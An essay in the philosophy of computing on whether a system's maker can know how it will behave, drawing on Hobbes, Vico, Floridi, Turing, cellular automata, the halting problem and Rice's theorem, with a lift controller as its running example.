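# Can knowing how a system was built ground confidence in its behaviour?

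## What the question asks, and the terms it needs

Maker's knowledge, also called constructive knowledge, is the knowledge someone has of a thing from having made it. The theory of knowledge and mathematical logic both bear on whether such knowledge can ground confidence in how a computing system will behave. For example, an engineer writes the controller for a lift, the program that takes in button presses and door signals and switches the motor on and off. She says that the lift will never move with its doors open, because she built it that way. The question is what entitles her to say so.

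People have two opposed intuitions about her claim. One is that nobody can know a thing better than the person who put each part of it in place for a purpose. The philosophers Thomas Hobbes and Giambattista Vico held this view in a general form. The other is that programmers can't learn everything about a program's behaviour from writing it, so having written it gives them no assurance about what it will do. People often cite a result called Rice's theorem in support of this second view.

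### Record, design and reasons

When the engineer says "I built it", she may mean that she has any of three kinds of knowledge. She may know the record, which covers who wrote each part, what reviews and tests the team carried out, and which version was installed in the building. She may know the design, meaning the code and the wiring diagram. Or she may know the reasons why the parts, working together, keep the lift car still while the doors are open. The distinction is rough, because the categories can overlap (a comment in the code belongs to the design and may state a reason), but people can have any one of the three without the others.

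Lift law already requires some of each. Under the European Union's *Directive 2014/33/EU* (2014), a manufacturer who submits a safety component such as a door lock for examination must supply drawings, the explanations needed to understand them, test reports, and an account of the steps taken to keep later copies consistent with the specimen. Other procedures in the directive have an outside body approve the manufacturer's quality system, and these rely much more on the record.

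A person can know a system's whole design and still not know whether the system is safe. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a short program that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs a forbidden operation if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Suppose the program controls a lift and the forbidden operation is opening the doors between floors. Its programmer can know every line, but the lift is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture is true. Nobody has proved or refuted the conjecture, although mathematicians know of no counterexample below 4 × 10¹⁸.

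A milder, real case is the control software of the Maeslant Barrier, a storm surge barrier in the Netherlands. *A Complete Formal Specification and Verification of the BESW software control system* (2025) reports a check of 40 statements about how the software should behave, drawn partly from conversations with leading experts on the barrier. One statement was that the process for opening a dock door finishes exactly when at least two limit switches indicate an open door. Of the 40 statements, 36 held immediately. Some of the rest needed changes to the model or to the requirement, and one was fundamentally incorrect. So people who had the design and expert advice still had something to correct in one statement out of ten. Their expectations were mostly right, but having the design did not make the check unnecessary.

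The computer scientist Peter Naur gave the best-known account of what the reasons add. In *Programming as Theory Building*, Naur (1985) held that a programmer who properly understands a program can explain why each part is what it is, and that this understanding goes beyond the program text and all its documentation. In one of his cases, a group that had written a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a machine can run, gave a second group the annotated text and extensive written design discussion so that they could extend it. In several major cases, the second group proposed patches that ignored facilities discussed at length in the documents and would have destroyed the compiler's simplicity. The original group spotted these cases instantly. Naur's evidence comes from his own experience and that of people he knew, and it concerns changing programs well more than guaranteeing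 what they do. He also thought that the final justification always rests on the programmer's direct, intuitive knowledge, but the engineer needs a good deal more than that if she wants other people to trust her when she says "never".

### Programs, specifications and properties

A program is a finite text of instructions that a machine can carry out. A specification is a precise statement of what a system must and must not do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* quotes the philosopher Raymond Turner as saying that a specification has "correctness jurisdiction over an artefact". If a lift doesn't match its specification, someone has to mend the lift, whereas they would correct a mere description that didn't match.

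The engineer's sentence is not yet a specification, because taken literally it rules out lawful lifts. The European Union's directive permits a car to move with its doors open within set zones, at a controlled speed, while it draws level with a landing. The directive also requires the car to stop if the doors open while it is moving. Stopping takes time, so if a passenger forced a door open, the engineer's sentence would be briefly false even for a lift that worked perfectly.

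Symbols do not remove the difficulty by themselves. *Hybrid Automata for Formal Modeling and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2015) contains a lift example in which op_i stands for "the door at floor i is open" and fl_i for "the lift is at floor i and is not moving". One of its requirements, in English, is that a door is never open at a floor where the lift is not present. The obvious translation is

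□(op_i → fl_i), for every floor i,

where □ means "at every moment" and the arrow means "if the first, then the second". But fl_i includes being at rest, so this formula excludes levelling with the doors open, and the English sentence does not.

The engineer could defend a narrower version of her first claim: outside the landing zones, the controller never powers the motor while a door is unlocked. This version covers the controller's commands but not the car's movement, because the car could also move if a brake slipped.

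This is a behavioural property, one that depends only on what a program does and not on how its text is written. *A Constructive Proof of Rice's Theorem and the Halting Problem* (2026) gives the exact condition. Write e ≃ f when the programs e and f behave alike on every input. Then P is a behavioural property if, for all e and f,

e ≃ f ⇒ (P(e) ⇔ P(f)).

Programs that behave alike either all have the property or all lack it. For example, one engineer might write the controller as a table of cases and another as nested conditions. If both programs send the same commands in response to the same signals, either both have the door property or neither does.

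A textual property is one that a reader can find in the program's text, such as having fewer than 2,000 lines or containing no instruction to power the motor. A textual property sometimes determines a behavioural one. For example, a program with no instruction to power the motor, and no means of acquiring one, will never power it.

What counts as behaviour depends on what the observer can detect. Pérez-Acle's observer sees a program's outward actions and its final answer but cannot measure time. Lift passengers care how long the lift takes to stop, but "stops within a second" is a behavioural property only if the observer can time the lift.

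### Predicting and verifying, never and eventually

Predicting a system means saying in advance what it will do, in detail or in outline. Verifying it means proving that it meets its specification, or checking every case to show that it does. An engineer cannot predict which floors a lift will visit tomorrow, because that depends on who presses which button, but she may still be able to verify that its doors meet their specification.

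Leave the landing zones aside and suppose that the controller keeps track of two facts, whether the motor is on and whether the doors are locked. It starts with the motor off and the doors locked, and it has four rules:

- It may switch the motor on only if the doors are locked.
- It may switch the motor off at any time.
- It may unlock the doors only if the motor is off.
- It may lock the doors at any time.

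The state to avoid is "motor on, doors unlocked". The motor can be switched on only if the doors are locked, and the doors can be unlocked only if the motor is off, so neither action can produce that state. Switching the motor off or locking the doors can't produce it either. Since the lift starts in a permitted state and no rule leads from a permitted state to the forbidden one, no sequence of rules can reach it, and we don't need to predict which sequence the lift will follow. This argument is also a fair example of knowing the reasons, because it explains what each "only if" in the program is for.

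In *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, Lamport (1977) applied reasoning of this kind to a harder case. One process puts messages into a buffer with room for b of them, another takes messages out, and their steps may interleave in any order. He noted that such programs have so many possible orders that exhaustive testing is impossible. He attached a statement to each point in each process and showed that the statements were true of the starting position. He also showed that no step of either process could take the system from a position where the relevant statements held to one where they failed. It follows that the number n of messages in the buffer always satisfies 0 ≤ n ≤ b.

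The same paper separates two types of property. A safety property states that something will not happen, and a liveness property states that something must happen. Lamport needed quite different techniques to prove the two. *EPspectra*, which describes a toolkit for signal-processing software, illustrates them with a lift, now a common example. The typical safety property is that the lift never moves while its door is open, and the typical liveness property is that it eventually comes if someone calls it. Passengers need both, because a controller that never powers the motor satisfies the safety property but leaves them waiting.

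A log permanently refutes the safety claim if it records a single moment with the motor on and the doors unlocked, but no log, however long, can refute the claim that the lift will eventually come, because it may still come. If the specification requires the lift to come within five minutes, anyone timing the wait can detect a failure. *EPspectra* accordingly treats a liveness property with a deadline as a form of safety property.

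### What a procedure can settle

A question about a class of programs is decidable if a single procedure always stops with the right answer for every program in the class. "Does the text contain an instruction to power the motor?" is decidable because a procedure can read the text to the end. "Given this list of signals, does the program power the motor with a door unlocked in its first thousand steps?" is also decidable because a procedure can run the program for a thousand steps and check. Since the definition requires one procedure for the whole class, an undecidable question may still be answerable for a particular lift.

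A property is confirmable when a single procedure eventually returns yes for every program that has it and never for one that lacks it. Take the property of powering the motor with a door unlocked at some point, again for a given series of signals. The procedure runs the program and checks each step for the fault. If the fault is there, it appears after some finite number of steps, and anyone can recheck the result by running the program for that many steps. If the fault is not there, this procedure runs forever without reaching a verdict. Pérez-Acle compares a confirming procedure to a smoke alarm, which is conclusive only when it rings. Decidable and confirmable properties differ in whether the procedure is sure to stop, not in how fast it runs.

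A formal system consists of axioms and rules of proof so exact that a machine can check every step. For example, a tiny system might have the axiom "0 is even" and a rule for inferring "n + 2 is even" from "n is even". Its proof that 6 is even takes four lines, which can be checked without understanding numbers. Most proofs in ordinary mathematics are what Lamport calls informal, and they are expected to convince an intelligent and sceptical reader.

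A formal system or a checker is sound if it never approves anything false. The tiny system is sound, but adding the axiom "1 is even" would make it unsound. But soundness alone is easy to achieve. A checker that rejects every lift controller is sound, because it never approves a bad one.

### Proof, probability and reasonable expectation

The engineer's "never" can be a stronger or weaker claim. If she offers a proof, she claims that no run of the controller breaks the specification, given certain assumptions about the machine that runs it. The argument from the four rules is such a proof.

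She might instead state a probability, say less than one failure in a hundred million journeys. That figure is meaningful only for a given population of journeys or programs, and the choice of population can matter a great deal. In Pérez-Acle's simulations, a short trial run was usually enough to tell correctly whether a randomly generated program was safe. But when he built programs to defeat particular checkers, every checker that stopped before the full time limit was wrong about the program built to defeat it.

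Or she may have a reasonable expectation, without a proof or a number. Her grounds would be enough for a sensible person to step into the lift: a certificate from an independent examiner, a careful team, years of service without trouble. Most confidence in machinery is of this kind. Passing tests can strengthen it, but as the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra pointed out, testing can reveal faults but never show that none remain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that testers can try only some of the possible inputs, and only for a limited time. The exception is a system small enough for someone to check every case, like the controller with four rules, where the check amounts to a proof.

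What she may claim depends on what she knows. Even a perfect record of reviews and tests does not prove that the doors and the motor will always work in coordination. A proof of that coordination does not establish how often a door sensor will report "locked" when the door is unlocked.

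## What a maker knows, and what does not follow from it

The lift engineer's reason, "because I built it that way", is short for an argument:

1. She knows the causes of the controller's behaviour, because she put them there.
2. The controller's behaviour follows from those causes.
3. So she knows how the controller will behave.

When an ordinary program runs on a working machine, its behaviour follows from its causes, since its code and inputs together fix every step. Philosophers have long defended the claim that makers know these causes, and it is largely right. But it does not follow that makers know how the program will behave, because a person can know facts that settle a question and still not know the answer.

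### Hobbes and Vico on knowing causes

Hobbes defended the claim about causes in the dedication of his *Six Lessons* (1656, in volume 7 of *The English works of Thomas Hobbes of Malmesbury*). He held that an art is demonstrable when the artist has the power to construct its subject. Geometry is demonstrable because we draw its lines and figures ourselves, and political philosophy because we make the commonwealth. We did not make natural bodies, so we can only reason from their effects to what their causes may be.

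Hobbes said "may be" because different causes can have the same effect. In another dedication, from 1662, he wrote that God could produce any effect in several ways. A natural philosopher who derives an effect from supposed motions has shown how it could come about. Hobbes thought this was just as useful as knowing how it did. Adams, in *Hobbes on Natural Philosophy as "True Physics" and Mixed Mathematics*, gives the example of sunlight. Hobbes thought he could prove in geometry what effects a certain circular motion must have. He could not know that the sun moves that way, so his physics showed only that if it does, heat and light will follow.

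An inspector who watches a lift from outside is in the position of Hobbes's natural philosopher. She could describe several controllers that would have produced all the journeys she has seen. The engineer has a real advantage in knowing which controller is in the machine room.

Hobbes also wanted definitions to tell the reader how to make the thing defined. For instance, a moving point makes a line, and a moving line makes a surface. Adams points out that Hobbes never explained how we come to know what a point is. In later works Hobbes also appealed to a "natural light" by which people grasp definitions, which Adams finds hard to reconcile with the idea that making gives us the knowledge. Adams also notes that Hobbes assumed a geometer who knew how he had constructed a figure could go directly to knowing its properties.

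Hobbes's own geometry shows how risky that assumption is. In a short tract in the same volume, he drew a quarter circle, constructed a straight line inside it, and argued that the line was exactly as long as half the arc. If the radius is r, his line has length (√10/4)r and half the arc has length (π/4)r, so his result requires π to equal √10, or about 3.162. Archimedes had proved some nineteen centuries earlier that π is less than 3 1/7, or about 3.143. Hobbes had written in 1656 that a maker only has to "deduce the consequences of his own operation". He had drawn every line in this figure himself and started from premises he thought nobody could deny, but he made a mistake in the deduction.

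Vico gave the idea its most famous form in 1710, in *On the Most Ancient Wisdom of the Italians*, where he wrote that the true and the made are interchangeable. Daboin's *Vico on the Meaning and Nature of Scientific Cognition* says that Vico understood science as knowledge of how a thing comes to be. In Vico's view, God made nature and contains all its elements, so only God understands it completely. He compared divine truth to a sculpture and human truth to a flat picture of one.

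Vico made an exception for mathematics. People can define a point without parts, although they cannot find one in the world or even picture one. As Croce (1913) explains in *The Philosophy of Giambattista Vico*, Vico thought that people create numbers and figures through their definitions and postulates and therefore know them perfectly. In Vico's words, "We demonstrate mathematics, because we create their truth". Physics qualifies only in part, because experimenters cannot make nature itself, only something like a piece of it. Vico accepted a claim about nature as true when it resembled what they had made. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Giambattista Vico* notes that he does not seem to have limited human knowledge to human products.

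A program can be understood partly as mathematics and partly as physics. The designers of its language defined what each instruction means, so a programmer can reason about the program's text much as a geometer reasons about a figure. But the machine that runs the text is a natural body, so the engineer's knowledge of it is conditional, as in Hobbes's physics: if the chip carries out each instruction as its manual describes, the motor will stay off.

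### Alice, Bob and Carol

Hobbes and Vico left it unclear how a maker's knowledge differs from a careful observer's. The philosopher Luciano Floridi tried to state the difference precisely in *What a maker's knowledge could be* (2016). He describes a chess game in which Alice, playing white, moves her king's pawn from e2 to e4. Bob, her opponent, sees the move and reports it to Carol, who is in another room.

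On Floridi's analysis, a person knows something if she holds a piece of information, the information is true, and she can give a correct account of it. The move is equally real for all three people, so any difference between them must lie in the information or in the account. Floridi tests the information by imagining that the move is announced to everyone. Carol could learn something from the announcement, but Alice and Bob could not, because they already hold exactly what it conveys. Alice therefore has no information about the move that Bob lacks.

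That leaves the account each can give of the move. Carol has none, because Floridi stipulates that she cannot appeal to Bob's reliability, so he says she is informed of the move without knowing it. Bob can say that he saw it, but his seeing the move did not make it happen, and if he had hallucinated a move to f4, the board would have been no different. Alice can say that she moved the pawn herself, as part of a strategy, so the act that informs her also makes the information true.

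Alice watched her own hand, so one could object that she knows about the move in the same way as Bob. Floridi agrees that she usually has Bob's kind of knowledge as well. To separate the two kinds of knowledge, he imagines her playing by correspondence, controlling a board she can't see. If she knows where the pawn on that board is, she knows it from having moved it.

Philosophers call knowledge a priori if someone could reach it by thinking alone, and a posteriori if it depends on observation. Carol can work out a priori that the pawn was either black or white. Bob's knowledge of the move is a posteriori. Floridi introduces the term "ab anteriori" for Alice's knowledge. A truth is ab anteriori if it could have been otherwise and someone can know it by acting on the world to make it true. Another of his examples is "you are fired". A manager who says this successfully doesn't need to check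 afterwards whether the person has been fired.

This is a good description of knowledge that makers have, but the lift engineer needs more. Alice knows that the pawn is on e4 because she put it there, but it does not follow that she knows whether the move wins, draws or loses against the best replies. Similarly, the engineer has ab anteriori knowledge that her program contains the rule "switch the motor on only if the doors are locked", which is a textual property. "The motor never runs while the doors are unlocked" is a behavioural property, and she learned it by checking what each of the four rules could do. A colleague who had not helped write the rules could have made the same check.

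Floridi also says several times that he is assuming Alice succeeded. He takes it that she has some knowledge and asks what kind it is. In another of his examples, Alice knows that Bob's coffee is sweet because she put two spoons of sugar in it. If somebody had filled the sugar jar with salt, she would be just as confident and would be wrong. His analysis therefore can't show that the engineer knows what she has built, because it starts from cases in which the maker knows.

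*A Defence of Constructionism* recounts Plato's argument in the *Cratylus* that the user of an artefact knows it better than its maker does, as a weaver knows a shuttle better than the carpenter who made it. Floridi, the paper's author, finds this puzzling, since a carpenter could hardly make a good shuttle without a firm grasp of its design. But users can know things about an artefact that its maker has missed. An engineer may know to the millisecond how long the lift doors stay open without realising that this is too short for someone in a wheelchair, and so be mistaken about what the controller's specification should have been.

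### When the maker fails

In *Intention* (1957), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe contrasted knowledge that we derive from the objects known with the practical knowledge that people have of their own intentional actions. She called practical knowledge "the cause of what it understands", a phrase from Thomas Aquinas. She also asked what happens to an agent's knowledge when the action goes wrong.

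In one of her examples, a man goes shopping with a list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. If the detective has written "butter" and the man bought margarine, the detective has to correct his record. If the man's own list says "butter", he can't put things right by crossing the word out and writing "margarine", because his mistake was in what he did.

In another example, Anscombe writes "I am a fool" on a blackboard with her eyes shut. She can say what she is writing without looking. But if something is wrong with the chalk, no words appear, even though she has done the same thing she would have done with working chalk. She acknowledged that it would be a funny sort of knowledge that was still knowledge when the thing known was not true. She answered that the mistake in such cases is in the performance, not in the judgement.

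Even if that answer is right, it can't reassure a passenger, who cares about the performance. In *Intending* (1978), Donald Davidson added a case in which the agent isn't even confident of succeeding. A man presses hard on his pen because he wants to make ten legible carbon copies. He doesn't know whether the tenth is coming out, but if it is, he is making it intentionally. So people can make something intentionally without knowing that they have succeeded.

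Programmers fail in this way too. In February 2014, Apple fixed an error in the code its devices used to check the identity of secure websites. A line telling the program to jump to the end of the procedure appeared twice in a row. The first copy took effect only if an earlier check had failed, but the second took effect every time, so the program skipped the remaining steps, including the check of the site's signature. A programmer who meant the code to check signatures could not have learned from that intention that it didn't.

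The engineer's intention still matters because, like a specification, it helps determine what counts as a fault. If the controller doesn't do what the engineer intended, the controller is what needs fixing. But the intention is not evidence that the controller behaves as intended.

### Turing on surprise

Even if every line of the program is exactly as the engineer believes it to be, she may still be unable to say what it will do. Alan Turing explained why in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), in reply to Ada Lovelace. She had written in 1843 that the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a general-purpose mechanical computer, could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". Turing considered a variant of her remark, that a machine can never take us by surprise.

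Turing answered that machines surprised him all the time. Often he had not calculated enough to know what to expect, or had calculated hastily, assuming for instance that the voltage at one point was the same as at another. By the time he ran the experiment, he had forgotten the assumption. He thought that people who denied that machines could surprise us were making an error to which philosophers and mathematicians are especially prone. They supposed that a mind that takes in a fact also takes in all its consequences.

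Some notation shows where this error enters the argument from making. Let K(p) mean "the engineer knows that p", where p describes the program, and let q describe its behaviour. If she has both K(p) and K(p → q), she can come to know q by inferring it. But the argument's premises supply only K(p) and p → q, so the behaviour follows from the program without her necessarily knowing that it does. An engineer has to work out the consequences of what she knows, unlike the imaginary knower whom logicians call "logically omniscient", who has already drawn them all.

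The amount of work varies enormously, and for the controller with four rules it takes a minute. Occasionally, having made the thing saves nearly all the work. Somebody who multiplies two 125-digit primes knows the factors of the product because she used them to make it. A stranger who sees only the product will find them very hard to work out. In 2020, a team of researchers needed about 2,700 years of processor time, spread over many machines, to factor a 250-digit number of this kind. Knowing how a lift was made rarely shows so directly whether it is safe, because its safety depends on how all the rules work together over every possible series of signals.

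### Wiener and Samuel

Ten years after Turing's paper, two experts on machines disagreed publicly about the same issue. One was Arthur Samuel, an IBM engineer who had written a program that played draughts and improved with practice. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), he reported that a computer could learn, in eight or ten hours of play, to play better than the person who had written its program.

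The mathematician Norbert Wiener saw learning machines of this sort as a warning. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he argued that machines could and did go beyond some of their designers' limitations, and might be dangerous as a result. He accepted that people could in principle eventually understand every element of a machine's behaviour, but he worried that they might understand it too late, because understanding could take far longer than the machine took to act, perhaps even generations.

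Samuel replied in the same journal, *Science*, a few months later, and called his article a refutation. He wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will of its own, and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". In his view, any intentions a machine seems to have are its programmer's, or are derived from them by rules the programmer set. He accepted that a machine might one day revise those rules or design a better machine, but only after someone had told it how to proceed.

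Samuel and Wiener can both be right. Samuel was defending the premise that the behaviour follows from the causes, and his draughts program is consistent with it. Wiener was denying that the programmer therefore knows the behaviour, and Samuel's program is good evidence that he was right. Samuel had put in everything that determined its moves, but he could not work out those moves at the board, or he would have played as well as the program did.

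But Wiener's point about speed is weaker when the engineer only needs to know that something will never happen. She doesn't have to keep up with the lift controller as it runs. She worked out the argument from the four rules in a minute, before anyone switched the lift on, and it covers a century of journeys. Speed matters when people plan to watch a machine and step in, or when they have found no such argument.

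### The Goldbach program

Some very short programs defeat their authors altogether. The program that Pérez-Acle describes, which searches for an exception to Goldbach's conjecture, needs only four steps:

1. Set n to 4.
2. Look for a prime p, no greater than n/2, such that n − p is also prime.
3. If there is no such p, open the lift doors between floors.
4. Add 2 to n and go back to step 2.

In its first five rounds, the program finds 4 = 2 + 2, 6 = 3 + 3, 8 = 3 + 5, 10 = 3 + 7 and 12 = 5 + 7. Each round ends because there are only finitely many candidates for p. The author can explain what every step is for, and given enough time she could predict the result of any particular round. But she can't say whether the doors will ever open, because the conjecture is unsettled.

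This shows that the argument from making is invalid. The author knows all the causes because she put them there, and the behaviour follows from them, yet she doesn't know the behaviour. The program also shows why Floridi's ab anteriori knowledge does not extend to everything that a maker brings about. If Goldbach's conjecture is true, then by writing the program she has made it true that the program will never open the doors between floors, but she is not in a position to know this.

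She lacks a mathematical result, and knowing more about how she built the program would not supply it. Suppose that the program instead tested odd numbers from 7 upwards and opened the doors if one of them was not the sum of three primes. Until recently, she would have been equally unable to say whether the doors would ever open. In 2013, Harald Helfgott published a proof, which mathematicians generally accept, that every odd number above 5 is the sum of three primes. From then on she could have said that the doors would stay shut, although nothing about the program or its history had changed.

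A long run without trouble would be some evidence, but it can mislead. In 1919, George Pólya considered whether, for every n from 2 upwards, at least half of the numbers from 1 to n have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeated factors separately. A program that opened the doors at the first exception would keep them shut for more than 900 million values of n, then open them at 906,150,257, which Minoru Tanaka identified in 1980 as the smallest exception.

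The Goldbach program may also behave in a way its author didn't expect if she runs it on a real machine. Suppose the machine stores n as an unsigned 32-bit number, as many small controllers do. The largest even number it can hold is 4,294,967,294, and when the program adds 2 to that, the result is 0. Zero is not the sum of two primes, so the doors open, whether or not Goldbach was right. An author who was thinking of the ordinary whole numbers would not have foreseen this because, like Turing with his voltages, she would have forgotten that she had assumed anything.

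Nobody writes lift controllers this way. Engineers usually try to write programs whose behaviour they can follow, and they can succeed, as the four-rule controller shows. We can't infer from the Goldbach program how often makers don't know what their products will do. The example also doesn't involve undecidability, since it concerns only one program and one unsolved problem.

### Irreducible computations and coarse descriptions

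The physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram has argued that a related kind of unpredictability is common, even in very simple systems. His main examples are cellular automata. The simplest consist of a row of black or white cells that update together according to a fixed rule. A cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can have eight patterns of colour, and a rule assigns black or white to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules, which Wolfram numbered from 0 to 255.

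Under rule 30, if a cell's left neighbour is white, the cell becomes black if it or its right neighbour is black, and white otherwise. If the left neighbour is black, these results are reversed. With 1 for black and 0 for white, the first rows grown from a single black cell are 1, 111, 11001 and 1101111. The pattern soon becomes so irregular that Wolfram used its central column as a source of random numbers.

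In *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics* (1985) and later in *A New Kind of Science* (2002), Wolfram called a process computationally irreducible if no method finds its outcome much faster than going through the steps. Rule 90, a cellular automaton that makes a cell black exactly when its two neighbours differ, is reducible. From a single black cell, the cell at distance d from the centre is black after t steps exactly when t + d is even and the binomial coefficient "t choose (t + d)/2" is odd. Comparing the binary digits of t and (t + d)/2 quickly shows whether the coefficient is odd, so a person with a pencil can find the colour of a cell in row one million from about twenty digits of each number.

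Nobody seems to have found such a shortcut for the central column of rule 30, but that doesn't prove none exists. In 2019 Wolfram offered a prize for settling whether finding the nth cell of the column takes work at least proportional to n. If rule 30 is irreducible, its maker, who can write the whole rule on one line, has no quicker way than anyone else to learn what the column contains.

The physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld asked whether irreducible processes might still be predictable in outline. In *Computational Irreducibility and the Predictability of Complex Physical Systems* (2004), they grouped the cells of an automaton into blocks and replaced each block with a single cell, which discards some of the detail. They then looked for cases in which the coarse row obeys a rule of its own. If f is one step of the original rule, P is the replacement of blocks of N cells by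 single cells, and g is one step of the coarse rule, the requirement is

P(f^N(x)) = g(P(x)) for every row x.

Running the original for N steps and then discarding the detail gives the same result as discarding the detail first and running the coarse rule for one step.

We can check this by hand for Rule 146. Under this rule, a black cell stays black only if both its neighbours are black, and a white cell turns black only if exactly one neighbour is black. From a random start, it produces an irregular pattern. Suppose three adjacent cells will all be black at the next step. If the middle one is white now, exactly one of its neighbours is black. But that neighbour is a black cell next to a white one, so it will turn white, which contradicts the supposition. So the middle cell is already black, and so are both its neighbours. Those neighbours can stay black only if the cells beyond them are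 also black. Three adjacent black cells therefore require five one step earlier, seven two steps earlier, and nine three steps earlier.

If we group the cells in threes and call a block black when all three of its cells are black, then a block will be black three steps from now exactly when it and the blocks on either side of it are black now. Under this coarse rule, a stretch of black blocks loses one block at each end every three steps, so we can say at once when it will disappear. The same reasoning shows that if the first row has no three adjacent black cells, no later row will have them. As with the lift's motor and doors, we can know this without predicting the pattern.

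Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse descriptions for 240 of the 256 rules, using blocks of two to four cells. These include rule 110, which Matthew Cook has proved can carry out any computation that a computer can, given a suitable first row. The remaining 16 are rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, and the variants made by swapping left with right or black with white. Israeli and Goldenfeld suspected that more computing power would let them find coarse descriptions for these too.

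The count is good evidence that some feature of an irregular process is often predictable, but much weaker evidence that any particular feature is. A coarse description can be used only to answer questions about the features it keeps. The one for rule 146 cannot be used to predict whether a given cell will be black at step 1,000, and for some rules the coarse description may leave out everything an observer cares about. Rule 30, Wolfram's favourite example, is among the rules for which no coarse description was found.

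Makers have an advantage over observers because they can choose rules for which the property they care about is easy to establish, and can leave everything else as unpredictable as they like. An observer has to accept whatever rules the system already has. This advantage is different from the one that the argument from making describes.

### Predicting the win and not the moves

Chess and Go programs seem to allow an even more attractive kind of partial prediction, of the outcome but not the moves. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, pointed out in blog posts in 2008 that he could not predict the moves of a much stronger chess player but could confidently predict that the player would beat him. Likewise, the people who write a chess program can predict that it will win, but they cannot predict every move, because then they could play as well as the program without its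 help.

Chess players have a formula for predictions of this kind. In the Elo rating system, a player rated D points above her opponent has an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. A lead of 400 points gives about 0.91, and a lead of 800 gives about 0.99. The formula uses only the results of past games. Anyone who looks up the ratings can make the prediction, and the program's author can't make a better one just by virtue of having written it.

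The prediction assumes that the program is trying to win the game its backers want it to win, and that the next opponent is reasonably like the earlier ones. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues tested the second assumption on KataGo, a Go program that plays far better than any human. They trained another program to exploit its weaknesses, and that program won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It won by leading KataGo to surround some stones with a large ring of its own, which KataGo evaluated as safe until it was too late to save, rather than by playing Go well in general. Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team and a strong amateur player, learned the method and won 14 games out of 15 without a computer's help, although the ratings strongly favoured KataGo.

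In draughts, by contrast, one prediction holds whoever the opponent is. *Checkers Is Solved* (2007), by Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues, reports a proof that the game is a draw if both sides play perfectly. The calculations had occupied dozens of computers, on and off, since 1989. If a program follows the proof, its makers can say that it will never lose from the opening position, even to an opponent trained to beat it, without knowing any of the moves in the games it will play.

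## What Gödel, Turing and Rice proved

If somebody settles Goldbach's conjecture, whoever wrote the Goldbach program will know whether her lift doors ever open between floors. She might want a general method that takes any program and works out whether it will ever do something it must not. Mathematicians have known since the 1930s that no such method exists. Most of the theorems concern every program at once, and drawing a conclusion about one program takes a further step. People often quote them loosely, as though they showed that nobody can know what a given program will do.

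### The program that does the opposite

A program halts on an input if it stops after a finite number of steps. According to the halting theorem, no procedure can take any program and any input, always stop, and answer correctly whether the program halts on that input.

To prove it, suppose that the engineer has such a procedure, and call it H. A program is a text, so it can serve as the input to another program or to itself. She builds H into a new program, q, which takes the text of a program p and does the following:

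1. Use H to find out whether p halts when its input is its own text.
2. If H answers yes, loop forever.
3. If H answers no, stop.

Then she runs q on its own text. If H outputs that q will halt, q loops forever, and if H outputs that q won't halt, q halts. H is wrong in both cases, which contradicts our assumption that it is always right.

The argument doesn't depend on how H works. Hamkins and Nenu (2024) point out in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* that it holds for essentially any notion of a computing machine. But the argument works only if q is one of the programs that H must judge. If H only has to judge programs without loops, it can answer yes every time, and q is not a counterexample because it contains a loop.

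Textbooks usually credit the theorem to Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers. Hamkins and Nenu report that the word "halt" does not appear there, and Turing designed his machines to run forever, printing the digits of a number. He proved that no procedure decides, for every machine, whether it will print infinitely many digits. He used this to show that no procedure decides whether a machine will ever print a given symbol. Stephen Kleene gave the familiar argument about halting in 1952, and Martin Davis introduced the name "halting problem" in 1958. Since the printing problem and the halting problem translate easily into each other, Hamkins and Nenu think it fair to give Turing qualified credit. His version is also closer to the engineer's question. If we replace "prints the symbol" with "powers the motor while a door is unlocked", we get her question for every possible controller.

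Anyone can confirm that a program halts by running it and waiting for it to stop, but no general procedure can confirm that a program runs forever. If one existed, the engineer could alternate steps of the two procedures until one returned yes. That would decide whether any given program halts, which the theorem rules out.

### Rice's theorem

Halting is only one behavioural property, and an engineer might hope that others are easier. Henry Gordon Rice proved that they are not. His theorem concerns the function that a program computes, which pairs each input with the program's answer, if it gives one. A property of computed functions is non-trivial if some program's function has it and some other program's function lacks it. Rice's theorem is then:

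For any non-trivial property P of computed functions, no algorithm decides, for every program, whether the function it computes has P.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, puts this compactly. If φₓ is the function that program x computes, the set

I_P = {x : φₓ ∈ P}

is undecidable whenever P is non-trivial.

The proof turns any procedure for deciding P into a procedure for deciding halting. Consider a program that never answers on any input, and suppose that its function lacks P. (If it has P, we can run the same argument for the property of lacking P, because deciding either one decides the other.) Since P is non-trivial, there is a program g whose function has P. Now take any program M and input w. To find out whether M halts on w, write a program T that does two things when it receives an input n:

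1. Run M on w and ignore the result.
2. Then behave like g on n.

If M halts on w, T always reaches the second step, so it computes the same function as g and has P. If M doesn't halt on w, T never produces an output, so it lacks P. An algorithm that decided P could therefore determine from T's text, without running T, whether M halts on w.

For example, let P be the property of doubling every number received, and let g be a one-line program that does so. Then T is a doubling program exactly when M halts on w. An examiner who could always tell whether a program doubles its input, however it was written, could also decide whether any given program halts on a given input.

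In *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, Rice (1953) originally stated the result for programs that list numbers and for properties of the sets they list. A lift controller acts on motors and doors, so the engineer needs a version that also covers actions. Pérez-Acle gives one by the same method, using a program that first runs M on w with no visible effect and then behaves like some chosen program.

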